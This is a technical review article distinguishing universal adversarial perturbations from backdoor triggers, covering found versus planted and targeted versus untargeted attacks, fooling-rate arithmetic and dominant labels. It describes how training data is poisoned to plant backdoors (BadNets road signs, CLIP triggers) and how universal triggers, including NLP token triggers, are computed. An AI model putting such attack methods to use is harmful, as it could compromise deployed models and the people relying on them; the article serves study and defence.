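# Universal adversarial triggers and backdoor triggers: flipping to any wrong label versus flipping to a chosen one

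## Two kinds of trigger and the two questions that separate them

Universal adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers are fixed patterns that cause a machine-learning model to give wrong answers when somebody adds them to its inputs. A universal perturbation exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, while a backdoor trigger works because somebody tampered with the training. Both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. Most early work concerned image classifiers, and researchers have since extended both attacks to text and audio.

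A common way of telling universal perturbations from backdoor triggers is convenient, but it merges two separate distinctions. On this account, a universal perturbation flips an input to any wrong label, while a backdoor trigger flips it to a label the attacker chose.

### Classifiers, boundaries and searches

A classifier is a function that maps an input to one label from a fixed list. An image enters as a list of pixel values, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per value. A neural network classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to minimise a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on a set of examples.

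After training, the weights are fixed and the classifier assigns a label to every point in the input space. The points that share a label form that label's decision region, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. A perturbation is a vector v that an attacker adds to the input x, so that the classifier receives x + v. If v moves the input across a boundary, the label changes. Attackers usually limit the size of v, for instance by capping the change to each pixel, so that a person notices little difference in the image.

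An attacker who can read the weights can use gradients to search for such a move. Training uses gradients to learn how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, whereas the attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss responds to small changes in the pixels. Raising the loss for the current label pushes the image into whichever region lies next, while lowering the loss for another label y moves the image towards y. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) builds on the one-step method −ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), which moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction lowers the loss L for the label y. Attackers who cannot read the weights can still search by trial and error, submitting inputs and observing the labels that come back.

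In poisoning, the attacker adds altered examples to the training data instead of searching for a trigger. These might be pictures with a certain pattern and a false label, and the model learns them along with the rest of the data. A clean model is one that nobody has poisoned or otherwise tampered with.

### One road sign, two attacks

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single, small change that alters a trained model's prediction when added to most inputs. The definition comes from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which sets two conditions on the perturbation v. Its size must stay under a cap ξ, and the probability that it changes the label of a randomly drawn image must be at least 1 − δ. In one of the paper's settings, no pixel value could change by more than 10, on images whose largest pixel value averaged about 250. A backdoor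 trigger is a pattern that an attacker has trained a model to respond to with behaviour the attacker chose.

Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, tested a clean classifier of US traffic signs on three Street View pictures: a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign. They tried plain black and white rectangles at every position that all three signs had in common, and kept the position where the classifier was on average most confident of a wrong label. With one black rectangle in the same place on each sign, the classifier labelled all three "pedestrian crossing". The experiment is useful as an illustration, but it used only three pictures and one network. The best black rectangle was also hardly small, at 40 by 50 per cent of the sign, and some of its effect probably came from hiding the sign.

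In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put the trigger in the training data. They pasted a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, onto pictures of stop signs, relabelled those pictures as speed-limit signs and trained a sign detector on a mixture of altered and ordinary pictures. The detector labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary pictures would have found nothing wrong. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

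Universal perturbations and backdoor triggers are hard to tell apart from the images and the returned labels alone. Both use a single pattern, fixed in advance, that works on images the attacker need not have seen and takes no further computation to use. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls the universal perturbation a "ghost" backdoor, since it has the effect of a backdoor in a model that may have none. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) makes the same connection and adds that the backdoor literature had mostly failed to acknowledge it.

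A universal perturbation shifts every input identically, as a backdoor trigger does, so one familiar way of telling adversarial attacks from backdoors fails here. *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020) distinguishes them by whether the attacker computes a new perturbation for each input or uses a trigger that shifts every input by the same distance in the same direction. That distinction fits ordinary adversarial examples, but it would group universal perturbations with backdoors.

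The two road-sign attacks differ in which signs they affect. The black rectangle worked on all three signs, whereas Gu and colleagues aimed the yellow square at a single source class, the class whose inputs are to be misclassified. Backdoors need not be restricted this way, and Gao and colleagues report that most backdoor attacks send marked inputs of every class to the target.

### Found or planted, named or unnamed

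The cases differ first in the origin of the weakness. Either the attacker found it in a finished model, or somebody planted it during training. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) classes universal perturbations as evasion attacks, which take place after deployment, and backdoors as poisoning attacks, which take place during training. It adds that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test inputs.

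The yellow square shows how much a trigger's origin matters. When Gu and colleagues showed the square to the honestly trained detector, its average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. A detector that they had poisoned to misread any sign bearing the square scored 1.3%. Most of the square's effect came from the poisoned training, so a backdoor attacker can pick almost any pattern, such as a flower or a pair of glasses, while someone who attacks a clean model has to use what the search returns.

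Attacks also differ in whether the attacker chooses the resulting label in advance. An attack is targeted if it succeeds only when the model outputs a particular label, the target label t, and untargeted if any change of label counts as success. If k(x) is the label the model gives to x, the untargeted condition is k(x + v) ≠ k(x) and the targeted condition is k(x + v) = t.

These conditions describe the attacker's goal, which may differ from the result. The classifier labelled all three of Etim and Szefer's signs "pedestrian crossing", but the attack was still untargeted because their search would equally have accepted "speed limit".

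The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. An attacker can aim for any wrong label or a chosen one, whether they search a clean model for a trigger or poison a training set. Gu and colleagues included both aims when they defined the attacker's goals in 2017. The literature has examples of all four combinations.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a perturbation that fools a clean model, without choosing a target label. Their algorithm adds up small changes until the model gives most images a different label. Hirano and Takemoto also used a clean model but required a particular label. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) did the same for text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Their universal adversarial trigger is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that pushes a model towards a specific prediction when joined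 to any input. It is therefore targeted by definition, even though its name resembles that of the untargeted perturbation.

The stop sign that becomes a speed-limit sign is the standard example of a backdoor with a chosen target label. The detector that scored 1.3%, from the same paper, had no chosen target; it was trained on marked signs with randomly chosen wrong labels. In *CUBA*, Wu and Zhang (2025) trained models to assign marked images to a range of wrong classes. *BadBone* (2026) describes a backdoor whose training labels are either random wrong classes or the next class in the list.

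| | No label named (untargeted) | Label named in advance (targeted) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in a finished model | The universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | The targeted universal perturbations of Hirano and Takemoto; the text triggers of Wallace and colleagues |
| Planted during training | The random-label sign attack of Gu and colleagues; the scattered labels of Wu and Zhang | The stop-sign attack of Gu and colleagues |

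The rows can overlap, because a trigger can be found first and then planted. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) describes an attacker who searches CLIP, a widely used pretrained model, for a universal perturbation that pulls images towards a chosen label, and then uses it as the trigger in a poisoned training set. The reasoning is that strengthening an existing flaw is easier than implanting a new one.

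### Two ways of counting success

The untargeted and targeted conditions each have a matching measure. Suppose an attacker adds the same pattern v to m test inputs.

- Fooling rate: the number of inputs for which k(x + v) ≠ k(x), divided by m.
- Attack success rate: the number of inputs for which k(x + v) = t, divided by m.

Etim and Szefer's black rectangle sticker caused all three signs to be misclassified as pedestrian crossings, so its fooling rate is three out of three. Its attack success rate would also have been three out of three if they had chosen "pedestrian crossing" as the target label beforehand, but zero if they had chosen "speed limit". Their best single white rectangle caused the stop sign to be classified as a 25 mph speed limit and the merge sign as a pedestrian crossing, but did not change the classification of the yield sign. Its fooling rate is two out of three, and its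 attack success rate is at most one out of three for any target label.

If we exclude inputs that the model already labels t, every targeted success also changes the label, so the attack success rate cannot exceed the fooling rate. But a high fooling rate does not guarantee a high attack success rate, because a trigger can have a fooling rate of 90% and an attack success rate of zero for a given label.

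Some studies include inputs that already belong to the target class, so even an attack that does nothing has a nonzero success rate. Hirano and Takemoto counted all 10,000 test images in their ten-class set, and a tenth of those belonged to the target class. A perturbation with no effect would therefore have scored about 10%. With a thousand classes, it would score about 0.1%, which is negligible.

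The fooling rate compares the model's new label with its previous label, not with the correct one, so an image that the model had wrong and now gets right counts as fooled. This matters on hard data because the model may make many errors before any attack. One of the thousand-class networks that Hirano and Takemoto attacked classified only 71.6% of unperturbed test images correctly. The 1.3% that Gu and colleagues report for their random-label attack is instead the model's accuracy on marked signs. The model therefore misclassified over 98% of them, but this is not an attack success rate, because the attack had no target label.

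Neither rate alone is enough to evaluate a backdoor, because an attacker who has altered the model must also keep it working on ordinary inputs, or the buyer will reject it. Gao and colleagues therefore pair the attack success rate with clean data accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger that the model labels correctly. A universal perturbation doesn't need this second measure because it doesn't change the model.

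### The usual summary

The claim that universal perturbations are untargeted and backdoors are targeted describes two opposite corners of the table. One corner contains triggers that are found and have no chosen target label, and the other contains triggers that are planted and have one. These are the most typical cases. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) states that a universal perturbation "does not have a specific target label", which is true of the original definition, and Gao and colleagues say that backdoor attacks are usually targeted.

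Others state the distinction without "usually". Wu and Zhang call the misclassifications that a universal perturbation causes "inherently unpredictable", and they believe that all backdoor attacks before their own were targeted. That belief is mistaken, because *BadNets*, the paper they treat as the start of the field, includes the random-label attack on road signs.

The word "unpredictable" is harder to judge. In *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) claim nearly the opposite, that images carrying a universal perturbation usually all end up in the same class. The two claims cannot both be right as stated, and which is closer to the truth depends on where inputs end up when the attacker has not chosen a target class. Three different road signs were all classified as pedestrian crossings, which is at least a reason to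 doubt that the labels vary unpredictably.

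## What the untargeted universal search asks for and what it establishes

Given a trained classifier k and m images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm searches for a single universal perturbation v, with size capped at ξ, that changes at least a share 1 − δ of the images' labels. It does not use the wrong label that an image receives. With δ = 0.2, for example, at least four in five images must change label.

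The size of v depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The max-norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single pixel value. Besides the max-norm cap of 10, the original experiments used an ℓ₂ cap of 2,000. Each cap is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average image, which for ℓ₂ was about 50,000.

### The search, step by step

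The search begins with v = 0 and goes through the images one at a time. For each image xᵢ it does the following:

1. Add the current v to xᵢ and see which label the classifier returns. If it already differs from k(xᵢ), go on to the next image.
2. If the label has not changed, find the shortest extra step r for which k(xᵢ + v + r) ≠ k(xᵢ).
3. Add that step to v.
4. If the new v exceeds the cap, replace it with the nearest vector that does not.

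After a full pass, the algorithm computes the fooling rate on the m images. It stops if the rate exceeds 1 − δ and otherwise starts another pass.

The shortest step in (2) moves the image just across the nearest decision boundary. For a neural network, no known method finds this step exactly with a reasonable amount of computation, so the algorithm estimates it with DeepFool, an earlier linear-approximation method by three of the same authors.

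The replacement in (4) is a projection, which under the max-norm clips each pixel. For example, if an image has only two pixels, v is (8, −3) and the new step is (4, 1), the sum is (12, −2), and a cap of 10 reduces it to (10, −2). The clipped vector may no longer move xᵢ across the boundary, and the algorithm doesn't check this before moving on.

A step that works for one image can undo the result for an earlier one. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out that nothing in the procedure keeps the network fooled on earlier images, so it may need several passes. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) timed the original code with 10,000 images on three networks, and it took from about an hour to nearly four hours, depending on the network.

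Taking the shortest step for each image is not the best choice for the whole set either. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), Dai and Shu got a 9% higher fooling rate by preferring steps that pointed in a similar direction to the previous one.

### Why the condition contains no destination

The condition k(xᵢ + v + r) ≠ k(xᵢ) requires only that the image's label change from k(xᵢ). In a problem with 1,000 classes, any of the other 999 will do. Each step moves the image into the class whose boundary is nearest at that point. If a picture of a cat lies at distance 3 from the region for "lynx" and 5 from the region for "doormat", the step leads to "lynx".

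The cat picture may not stay there, because the algorithm keeps adding steps for other images and these move the cat picture too, perhaps into "doormat" after all. Either result counts as a success, since the stopping rule only counts changed labels. To get a chosen label, Hirano and Takemoto had to replace this rule with a different condition.

Later methods mostly drop the image-by-image steps, but their untargeted versions still push inputs away from something rather than towards a particular label. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) uses gradients to raise the average loss over a batch of images. An image's loss is high whenever the classifier gives its correct label a low probability, regardless of which other label becomes most likely. Because the usual loss has no upper limit, one image with an enormous loss could raise the average without any other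 image changing its label, so Shafahi and colleagues cap each image's contribution. Their method found perturbations 13 times faster than the original method did.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, attack CLIP in a similar way. CLIP represents images and texts as vectors in a common space. Their untargeted search makes the perturbed image's vector as different as possible from the original's, whichever direction it moves in. Their targeted search moves the image's vector towards the vector for a text that the attacker has written.

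### Six networks in 2017

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published their results in 2017, and the networks they attacked are now old. They computed each perturbation from 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using ten images per class on average. They then added it to 50,000 validation images that the search had not used. The last column below gives the range of fooling rates when they tried one network's max-norm perturbation on the other five networks.

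| Network attacked | Fooling rate, ℓ₂ cap of 2,000 | Fooling rate, max-norm cap of 10 | Fooling rate on the other five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |

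The rates on the validation images were at most 2.4 percentage points below those on the images used in the search, so the perturbations generalized to new images. Even a search on 500 images, fewer than one per class, produced a perturbation that changed GoogLeNet's label on more than 30% of the validation images.

On CaffeNet, random noise vectors of ℓ₂ length 2,000 changed only 10% of labels, while the universal perturbation changed about 85%. The paper estimates that a random vector would need a length of about 20,000 to change a typical image's label.

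The proposed explanation is that decision boundaries near different images tend to face in related directions. For each of many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest step across the nearest boundary, which is perpendicular to the boundary where it crosses. Most of these steps lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space. If they had pointed in unrelated directions, no single vector could have changed labels much more often than noise does. To test the idea, the researchers drew a random vector from the span of the 100 leading directions and added it to images that hadn't been used to find them, which changed nearly 38% of the labels. This is good evidence for shared directions, though the test covered only one network. Shared directions explain why one vector can change the labels of many images, but not which labels those images receive.

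The transfer results matter in practice, though they are weaker than the word "universal" might suggest. Among these six networks, an attacker who cannot see inside one can compute a perturbation on another and still change between two-fifths and three-quarters of the labels the first one assigns.

Later researchers have not always obtained such high rates from the 2017 method. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, used the same number of training images and a cap of 10. In their comparison of transfer between networks, the 2017 method fools GoogLeNet on 55.0% of images and ResNet-152 on 57.4%, compared with 78.9% and 84.0% originally. With 500 images, its rate on GoogLeNet is 15.9%, about half the original. The cause of the gap is unclear, though differences in code or in the number of passes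 could produce it. Others who run the algorithm may therefore not get the 2017 rates.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried to make the network more resistant through further training. They computed ten perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes over the data, adding one of the ten to each image with probability one half. They then repeated the search on the fine-tuned network and found a perturbation with a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning. A second round of fine-tuning gave 80.0%, so repeating it didn't help.

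Those figures are for new perturbations computed after training. A network can learn to resist ten particular vectors and still be vulnerable to many others. Shafahi and colleagues got much better results by continually updating the perturbation during training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, an ordinarily trained network classified 9.2% of images correctly under their universal attack, while one trained their way classified 91.8% correctly. CIFAR-10 is a far easier problem than ImageNet, but the result suggests that the 2017 defence failed partly because its pool of perturbations was fixed.

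### Newer models and other measures

Zhang and colleagues report fooling rates between 92.9% and 98.4% on five older networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152), which leaves little room for improvement. Researchers still use these five as a standard test. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) evaluates on all of them and four other convolutional networks, and uses the original paper's definition of the fooling rate.

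Most large vision models are now vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Convolutional networks such as GoogLeNet instead slide small filters across the image. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites several recent studies as evidence that universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks have limited effect on transformers. This does not mean that transformers have no universal perturbations of their own.

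Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, searched directly on a transformer for a perturbation that would survive small rotations, shifts and changes of contrast. They counted it as surviving an alteration if it still changed the labels of more than 60% of test images. It survived 88.5% of the random alterations they tried, but perturbations moved between the transformer and convolutional networks, in either direction, survived only 32% to 43%. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar loss when they applied perturbations computed on transformers to the five older networks, where average fooling rates were 39.5% to 54.6%.

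A perturbation transfers better when the attacker computes it on many models. Huang and colleagues used a pool of 64 CLIP image encoders, which included both kinds of network, and tested on nine encoders outside that pool. With a max-norm cap of 12 instead of 10, a single perturbation removed on average 63.4% of the encoders' ImageNet accuracy. It also lowered the scores of four vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them, by 4% to 67% depending on the model and the task. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes one perturbation that works across several transformer-based models for reading tissue images.

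Huang and colleagues calculate the 63.4% by dividing the accuracy lost by the accuracy before the attack. For example, an encoder that drops from 70% to 25.6% has lost 63.4% of its accuracy. The figure is not a fooling rate like the 78.9% from 2017. Unlike a fooling rate, this measure can be negative. One earlier method scored below zero on a captioning task because the model's captions scored slightly better with the perturbation than without it.

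*LAMP* (2026), which attacks models that take several images at once, counts the share of perturbed examples that lead to an incorrect output. Its average on one such model, Mantis-CLIP, is 71.9%, compared with 51.5% for the strongest earlier attack. Both papers call their measure an "attack success rate", and Xu and Singh use nearly the same name for a fooling rate. None of these figures is the share of inputs that reach a target label. Recent work shows that universal perturbations remain a problem for current models, but because the measures differ, it doesn't show whether the rates have gone up or down since 2017.

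### What a successful search leaves open

If the search finds a vector that changes 80% of labels under a cap of 10, a smaller vector may well do the same. The search adds together many steps, each the shortest for its own image, and their sum need not be short. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say they were not looking for the smallest perturbation, so their result puts an upper limit on the size needed. A failed search establishes even less, because another order of images or another method might have succeeded under the same cap.

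The search may also never end. If no vector under the cap fools the required share, the stopping rule can't be met. Even when a suitable vector exists, projection and later steps can keep undoing earlier progress. Shafahi and colleagues note that the 2017 loop isn't guaranteed to converge, so anyone who runs it needs to limit the number of passes.

A network also has more than one universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled their images into five different orders and obtained five different perturbations for GoogLeNet. They compared each pair by the normalised inner product, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. No pair exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. The five perturbations did share a visible pattern. Two unrelated random directions in a space of some 150,000 dimensions would usually have an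 inner product of only about 0.003, so values up to 0.1 are compatible with some common structure. Each perturbation is still only one of many for the network, and one from another shuffling might send the same image to a different label.

A high fooling rate also holds only for the exact conditions of the test. Xu and Singh slightly altered standard universal perturbations for an ImageNet network before adding them to images. The fooling rate never stayed above 60% after random rotations of up to 20 degrees, and it stayed above 60% in 35.9% of trials after shifts of up to two pixels in each direction.

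The fooling rate is computed without the correct labels, so it does not by itself establish the claim by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that their perturbations cause images "to be misclassified with high probability". Combined with the model's accuracy, however, it gives a lower bound on how many images went from a correct label to an incorrect one. Let F be the fooling rate and a the model's accuracy before the attack. The model had already misclassified 1 − a of all images, so even if every one of those flipped, at least F + a − 1 of all images went from a correct label to an incorrect one. With a fooling rate of 78.9% and an accuracy of 70%, that is at least 48.9% of all images. The other flipped images, at most 30% of all images, could have gone from one wrong label to another or from a wrong label to the right one.

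Conversely, a loss of accuracy sets a minimum for the fooling rate F. If an image was classified correctly before and incorrectly after, its predicted label must have changed, so F is at least the accuracy before minus the accuracy after. An encoder whose accuracy fell from 70% to 25.6% has a fooling rate of at least 44.4%.

This part of the definition can change without anyone noticing. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* gives a version of the algorithm that compares the perturbed prediction with the dataset label instead of the model's earlier prediction. An image that the model misclassified from the start then needs no step, because its predicted label already differs from the dataset label.

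### What a fooling rate implies about labels

We can infer only a little about labels from a fooling rate. Suppose a classifier has K labels and a perturbation with fooling rate F flips F · m of m images. Each flipped image gets one of the K labels, so the average is F · m / K flipped images per label, and at least one label must have received that many or more.

If there are 10 classes and 900 of 1,000 images flip, some label receives at least 90 of the flipped images. Finding out which label requires counting. A label that the attacker chose beforehand may receive none, because all 900 images can go to the other nine labels.

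Two cases can have the same fooling rate but opposite patterns. Suppose the classifier initially assigns 100 images to each of its ten labels.

- In the first case, the perturbation sends every image to label 3. The 100 images that already had label 3 keep it and the other 900 change, so the fooling rate is 90%.
- In the second case, 90 images from each label move to the next label in the list, and those from the last label move to the first. Again 900 images change and the fooling rate is 90%, but each label receives only 90 new images and still has 100 in total.

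An attacker targeting label 3 would count 1,000 successes in the first case and 100 in the second, including images that already had that label. A perturbation with no effect would also have scored 100. If all the original labels were correct, accuracy is 10% in both cases, so a fall in accuracy doesn't distinguish them either. Shafahi and colleagues reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 95.2% to about 13%, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether nearly all images received the same label or the errors were spread across all ten.

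If the attacker picks one of the ten labels at random as the target, no perturbation raises the average success rate. Each image gets exactly one label, so the shares of images under the ten labels add up to 100%, and their average is 10% with or without a perturbation.

On ImageNet the guarantee is very weak. A fooling rate of 78.9% on 50,000 images means 39,450 changed labels. Divided among 1,000 classes, this guarantees only that some class receives at least 40 images, less than a thousandth of the set. The fooling rate is therefore compatible with a nearly even spread. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had to check which labels the flipped images received to find that dominant labels take in a large share of them.

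The implication from a targeted result is much stronger. Let A be the share of inputs that have label t after the attack, and B the share that had it before. Every input that ends with label t either had that label already or changed to it. A can therefore be no larger than B + F, which gives

F ≥ A − B.

If 95% of inputs end with label t and 10% started with it, the fooling rate is at least 85%. Subtracting the starting share, B, matters most when there are few classes. If a perturbation has no effect, the final share, A, equals B, and the formula correctly gives a minimum fooling rate of zero.

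With 1,000 equally common classes, B is about 0.1%, so a targeted perturbation that sends 95% of images to its label has a fooling rate of at least 94.9%. From an untargeted perturbation's fooling rate of 94.9% alone, one can infer only that some unknown label received at least 0.09% of the images.

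## Where inputs land when no label is named

Researchers usually find that most inputs flipped by an untargeted universal perturbation receive one of a few labels, and sometimes more than nine-tenths receive the same label. A label that receives a large share of the flipped inputs is called a dominant label.

Dominant labels are hard to reconcile with Wu and Zhang's description of these misclassifications as "inherently unpredictable". That phrase could mean any of three things:

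- The attacker did not choose the label.
- The attacker could not know the label before running the search.
- The flipped inputs scatter at random, so that every wrong label receives a similar share.

The first two can be true when the last is false. Suppose someone rolls a die once and labels every image with the number that comes up. All the images then have the same label, though nobody chose it or knew it beforehand.

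Wu and Zhang list the scope of a universal perturbation as "uncontrolled random" and write of "entirely random misclassification". They seem to mean that inputs scatter randomly across wrong labels, as well as that the attacker doesn't choose the label. Both phrases come from a general comparison of attack types that includes no measurements.

### The label graph

In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with one node per label and an arrow from one label to another if their universal perturbation sent most validation images of the first class to the second. The graph fell into separate pieces, and within each piece nearly all the arrows pointed to one label, even though the search for the perturbation had not specified a target label.

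Images scattered evenly across labels would not produce such a graph, but the graph doesn't show how many images each dominant label received. An arrow looks the same whether 51% or 100% of a class's images move to the new label. A class whose images scatter widely has no outgoing arrow, and the published drawing leaves out labels with no arrows. The graph also has several dominant labels for a single perturbation, so a label can be dominant without receiving every image.

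A small student replication, Radji's *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, found a looser pattern. Radji fitted VGG-11, a smaller relative of the networks in the 2017 paper, with a new final layer for the 20 classes of the VOC2012 photo collection. A search on 1,000 images reached a fooling rate of 56%, short of Radji's 80% target. Some labels again attracted many more images than others, but images also tended to move within their own category, with cats and dogs exchanging labels, for instance.

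Radji does not report what share of images went to each label, and a VOC2012 photograph can contain several objects, so some flips may be from one object in the picture to another. Still, the content of the image apparently matters when the perturbation is fairly weak, since otherwise cats and buses would go to the same labels.

### How much the commonest label receives

The best counts for images come from Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*. Their untargeted search uses no labels and makes the network's representation of each perturbed image, just before the final layer, as dissimilar as possible from that of the original. They kept the cap of 10 on the change to each pixel value and tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

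They then computed the dominance ratio, the share of all perturbed images that receive one of the k most common labels. Without a perturbation, each label accounts for about 0.1% of the images. The last three networks in the table are vision transformers.

| Network | Fooling rate | Share with the commonest label | Share with the five commonest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% | 60.6% |
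| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| VGG-16 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| VGG-19 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 51.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.6% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.5% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| DeiT-S | 83.5% | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| DeiT-B | 85.6% | 79.3% | 81.1% |

AlexNet and VGG-19 have the same fooling rate, but the most common label accounts for about a third of the images on one model and more than nine-tenths on the other. DeiT-B has a lower fooling rate than AlexNet, yet about 93% of its flipped images go to one label. ResNet-50 assigns most images to a handful of labels.

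Ye and colleagues also gave each of the nine networks the perturbation without an image. Each network assigned the perturbation the same label it most often assigned to perturbed images. That label was "brain coral" for GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, and a different one for each of the other six.

These figures come from one search method, and the 2017 algorithm may produce less concentration. But it does produce dominant labels outside image classification. In *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) ran an audio version of it ten times on one network that sorts short recordings into twelve classes: ten spoken commands such as "left" and "stop", plus "silence" and "unknown".

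"Left" was the most common wrong label in six runs, "unknown" in three and "up" in one. The most common label accounted for between 50% and 94% of the flipped recordings, compared with about 9% if they had been spread evenly over the eleven wrong labels. The perturbations were fairly weak, with an average fooling rate of 38%, so even the most dominant label received less than half of all recordings.

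Vadillo and colleagues then changed the search to avoid "left", and "unknown" became the most common wrong label in nine of ten new runs. When they excluded both, the most common wrong label was "up" in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one. The tendency to concentrate on a few labels therefore seems more stable than which labels those are. The average fooling rate fell to 34.9% when they excluded "left" and 33.8% when they excluded both, which suggests that the original search had settled on the labels that were easiest to reach.

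### Large regions or dominant features

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space. If so, an image pushed out of its own region is likely to land in one of these large ones. They offered this as a guess and didn't measure the regions.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) offer a different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They argue that a universal perturbation contains features that the network recognises, and that these overwhelm the features of the image. They record the network's logits, which are its scores for all the labels before it converts them to probabilities, for the image a, the perturbation b and their sum c = a + b. They call these logits L_a, L_b and L_c.

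They then use the Pearson correlation to see whether L_c resembles L_a or L_b more closely. For two lists X and Y, it is

PCC(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y),

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. It is 1 if one list rises exactly in line with the other, 0 if there is no linear relation and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises.

In an invented example, a network has the labels "cat", "dog" and "coral". The image alone scores (6, 2, 1), the perturbation alone scores (5, 1, 9) and their sum scores (6, 0, 9). The sum's scores have a correlation of 0 with the image's scores and about 0.98 with the perturbation's. The network labels both the sum and the perturbation "coral", and the image has almost no influence on the overall pattern of scores.

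Zhang, Benz and colleagues first checked the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time. In the other 555, the network gave the sum a third label, and the two correlations were closer together.

When a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" was added to an image, the model's scores for the sum had almost no correlation with its scores for the image alone, and a much higher correlation with its scores for the perturbation alone. The researchers conclude that the image behaves like noise added to the perturbation, rather than the reverse. For perturbations computed for a single image, the scores for the sum correlated more strongly with those for the image.

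The "sea lion" perturbation was targeted, however, so its search was designed to build up one label's features. An untargeted universal perturbation still dominated, but less strongly. The main analysis also uses only one image and one network. The same group's *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (2021) reports that, for untargeted perturbations, the average logits over many perturbed images are roughly proportional to the logits of the perturbation alone. It calls the dominant label a "pseudo-target class", meaning a target that the optimization produces without anyone specifying it.

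*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) supports the idea that the perturbation's features take over, though again with targeted perturbations. Adding such a perturbation sharply lowered the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, inside the network's layers. The researchers take this to mean that the network settles on the target label at an earlier layer than usual.

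If region size determines where images land, the destination should depend mainly on the network, and different perturbations of similar size should lead to the same labels. If features determine it, different perturbations can lead to different labels, and the label the network gives a perturbation by itself should predict where the perturbed images land. Ye and colleagues found this match on all nine networks, which fits the feature account well. It doesn't refute the region-size account, because the perturbed images and the perturbation by itself might both fall in one label's enormous region.

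The speech experiments distinguish between the explanations better. Vadillo and colleagues gave their network a million random inputs to estimate which label had the largest region. The network labelled all of them "silence", which was never a dominant label. This is evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, but the test is rather crude. Each random input was in effect a second of loud static with an ℓ₂ length of about 73, while the perturbations measured at most 0.1. A label could occupy little of the whole input space and still have a large region close to real recordings.

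They next searched, without using any recordings, for small vectors that the network would confidently assign to a chosen class when given the vector alone. When added to real recordings, these vectors behaved like universal perturbations, and on average between 83% and 96% of the recordings that flipped went to the vector's class. This worked for all twelve classes, including those that had never been dominant.

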